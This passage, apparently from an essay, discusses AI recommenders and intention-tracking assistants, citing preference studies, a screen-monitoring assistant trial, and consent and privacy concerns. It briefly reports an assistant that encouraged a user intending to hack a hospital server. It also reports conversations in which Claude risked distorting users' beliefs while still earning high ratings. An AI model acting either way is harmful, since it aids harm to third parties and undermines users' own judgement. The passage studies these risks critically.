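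Some users try to train the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes someone who wants calm music for work but stays longer with a favourite singer's distracting songs. Suppose they play ten songs when they start with the singer and four when they start with calm music. A system that maximises listening will favour calm music only if they refuse the singer more than 60% of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later, so only people who look far enough ahead will do it. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort and brings no reward, such as an extra click, makes this much easier.

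A delivery app could have a button for "I'm trying to cook this week". Pressing it would be good evidence that the user is tempted by takeaway and knows it, because someone who just likes takeaway has no reason to press it. Not pressing it would be only weak evidence against temptation, since people who don't expect to be tempted see no need for the button.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) concludes that a recommender could hardly respect people's wishes about what attracts them without asking about those wishes. For example, a person may click on celebrity gossip while wishing it didn't attract them, and clicks cannot reveal that wish. The paper also concludes that a recommender should explain why it shows each item.

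### Trials of assistants

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that compares what people do on their computers with what they said they would do. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more precise. The assistant then checks the screen every two seconds and scores how far the activity departs from the intention. If the user seems distracted for four seconds, the assistant politely asks whether they would like to return to the task, and repeats the message every 30 seconds until they do. Users can mark a message as wrong and say why.

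On a set of recorded sessions, the opening questions raised the share of moments the assistant classified correctly from 80.5% to 87.1%. Adding simulated corrections from users raised it only to 87.8%.

In a three-week trial, 22 students and job seekers used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was the assistant, another asked for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and the third only recorded the screen. Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, a difference of just under three minutes in an average session of about 46 minutes. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions with the assistant, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23 with the reminder.

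The same language model sent the messages and measured the distraction, so participants may partly have learned what it would accept. Participants' own ratings showed a result in the same direction, but they were only weakly related to the model's measurements.

The trial also shows how much a question can change behaviour. Participants rated their concentration at 2.90 out of 5 when the program only recorded them, 3.34 with the simple reminder and 3.74 with the assistant. About half of the total improvement came with stating an intention and seeing it again. Some participants said that being recorded also affected them. An assistant that asks every morning about dinner may help the person, but also bias the measurement by making them look less tempted than they would be on their own.

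But participants found the assistant and its messages more disruptive than either of the other programs, and about 40% complained in interviews about interruptions or extra effort.

This assistant doesn't try to find out why someone has left their task. A student who stops revising because the exam has been cancelled gets the same message as one who has drifted into online shopping. A third reply, "My plan has changed because…", would separate some of these cases. Someone who gives a reason they had accepted in advance, such as a late train, has probably responded to new information. Someone who returns to the task at once was probably tempted or had lost track of what they were doing.

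An assistant that settles on an explanation must decide whether to share it with the person, and *Who's in Charge?* gives a reason for caution. In the 1.5 million conversations it covers, some users asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions. The most common severe risk, distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk, so high ratings are poor evidence that an assistant is helping people act on their own judgement.

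If the assistant tells the person that they are giving in to temptation, they may believe it and accept the offer to block the app for that reason. The assistant would then count their acceptance as confirmation. It would be safer to show them the record, for example that they expected the last five recipes to take an hour each and the average was 25 minutes, and ask what they make of it.

### Consent and privacy

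In the study by Choi and colleagues, one participant switched the assistant off before making payments, and another felt uneasy when it commented on a private chat. The researchers masked sensitive details in stored images and discarded the originals, but the system still sent screen contents to an outside company's language model. The images could also include messages from people who had not agreed to take part. Choi and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's device.

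In the dinner example, the assistant can often ask "Did you get home on time?" instead of collecting a location history, and count home-cooked dinners instead of keeping a record of the screen. It can weigh the loss of privacy, along with time and annoyance, against what it expects to learn from each test, so that it chooses an intrusive test only when it expects much more information than a simple question would give.

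People also need to know that they are part of an experiment. Read and van Leeuwen could tell employees that they had no record of the first snack choice, but an assistant that people rely on every day should not falsely claim this, or give a false cooking time to see what happens. It can ask for consent to the whole plan in advance by saying, "On some evenings I'll tell you how long the recipe takes, and on others I won't. After a month I'll show you whether it made a difference." The person then knows about the comparison but not what will happen on a given evening.

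Asking for consent once at the start isn't enough, because people can't foresee everything an assistant will infer from their dinners. Cofone argues that when people are uncertain about what will happen to their data, the law should require clearer explanations and let them revisit earlier disclosures, including through a right to have data erased. Each month, the assistant could show the person its current conclusions and let them correct them, delete them or end the tests.

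A block on the takeaway app needs a way out as well. The person could lift it by giving a reason, which would let them order on the evening of the late train and tell the assistant why they wanted to. The assistant also should not defend every plan that someone makes in the morning. Choi and colleagues found that their assistant would encourage a user whose stated intention was to hack into a hospital server. If someone plans to eat nothing all day and then orders takeaway at seven, the assistant should not help them keep to the plan.
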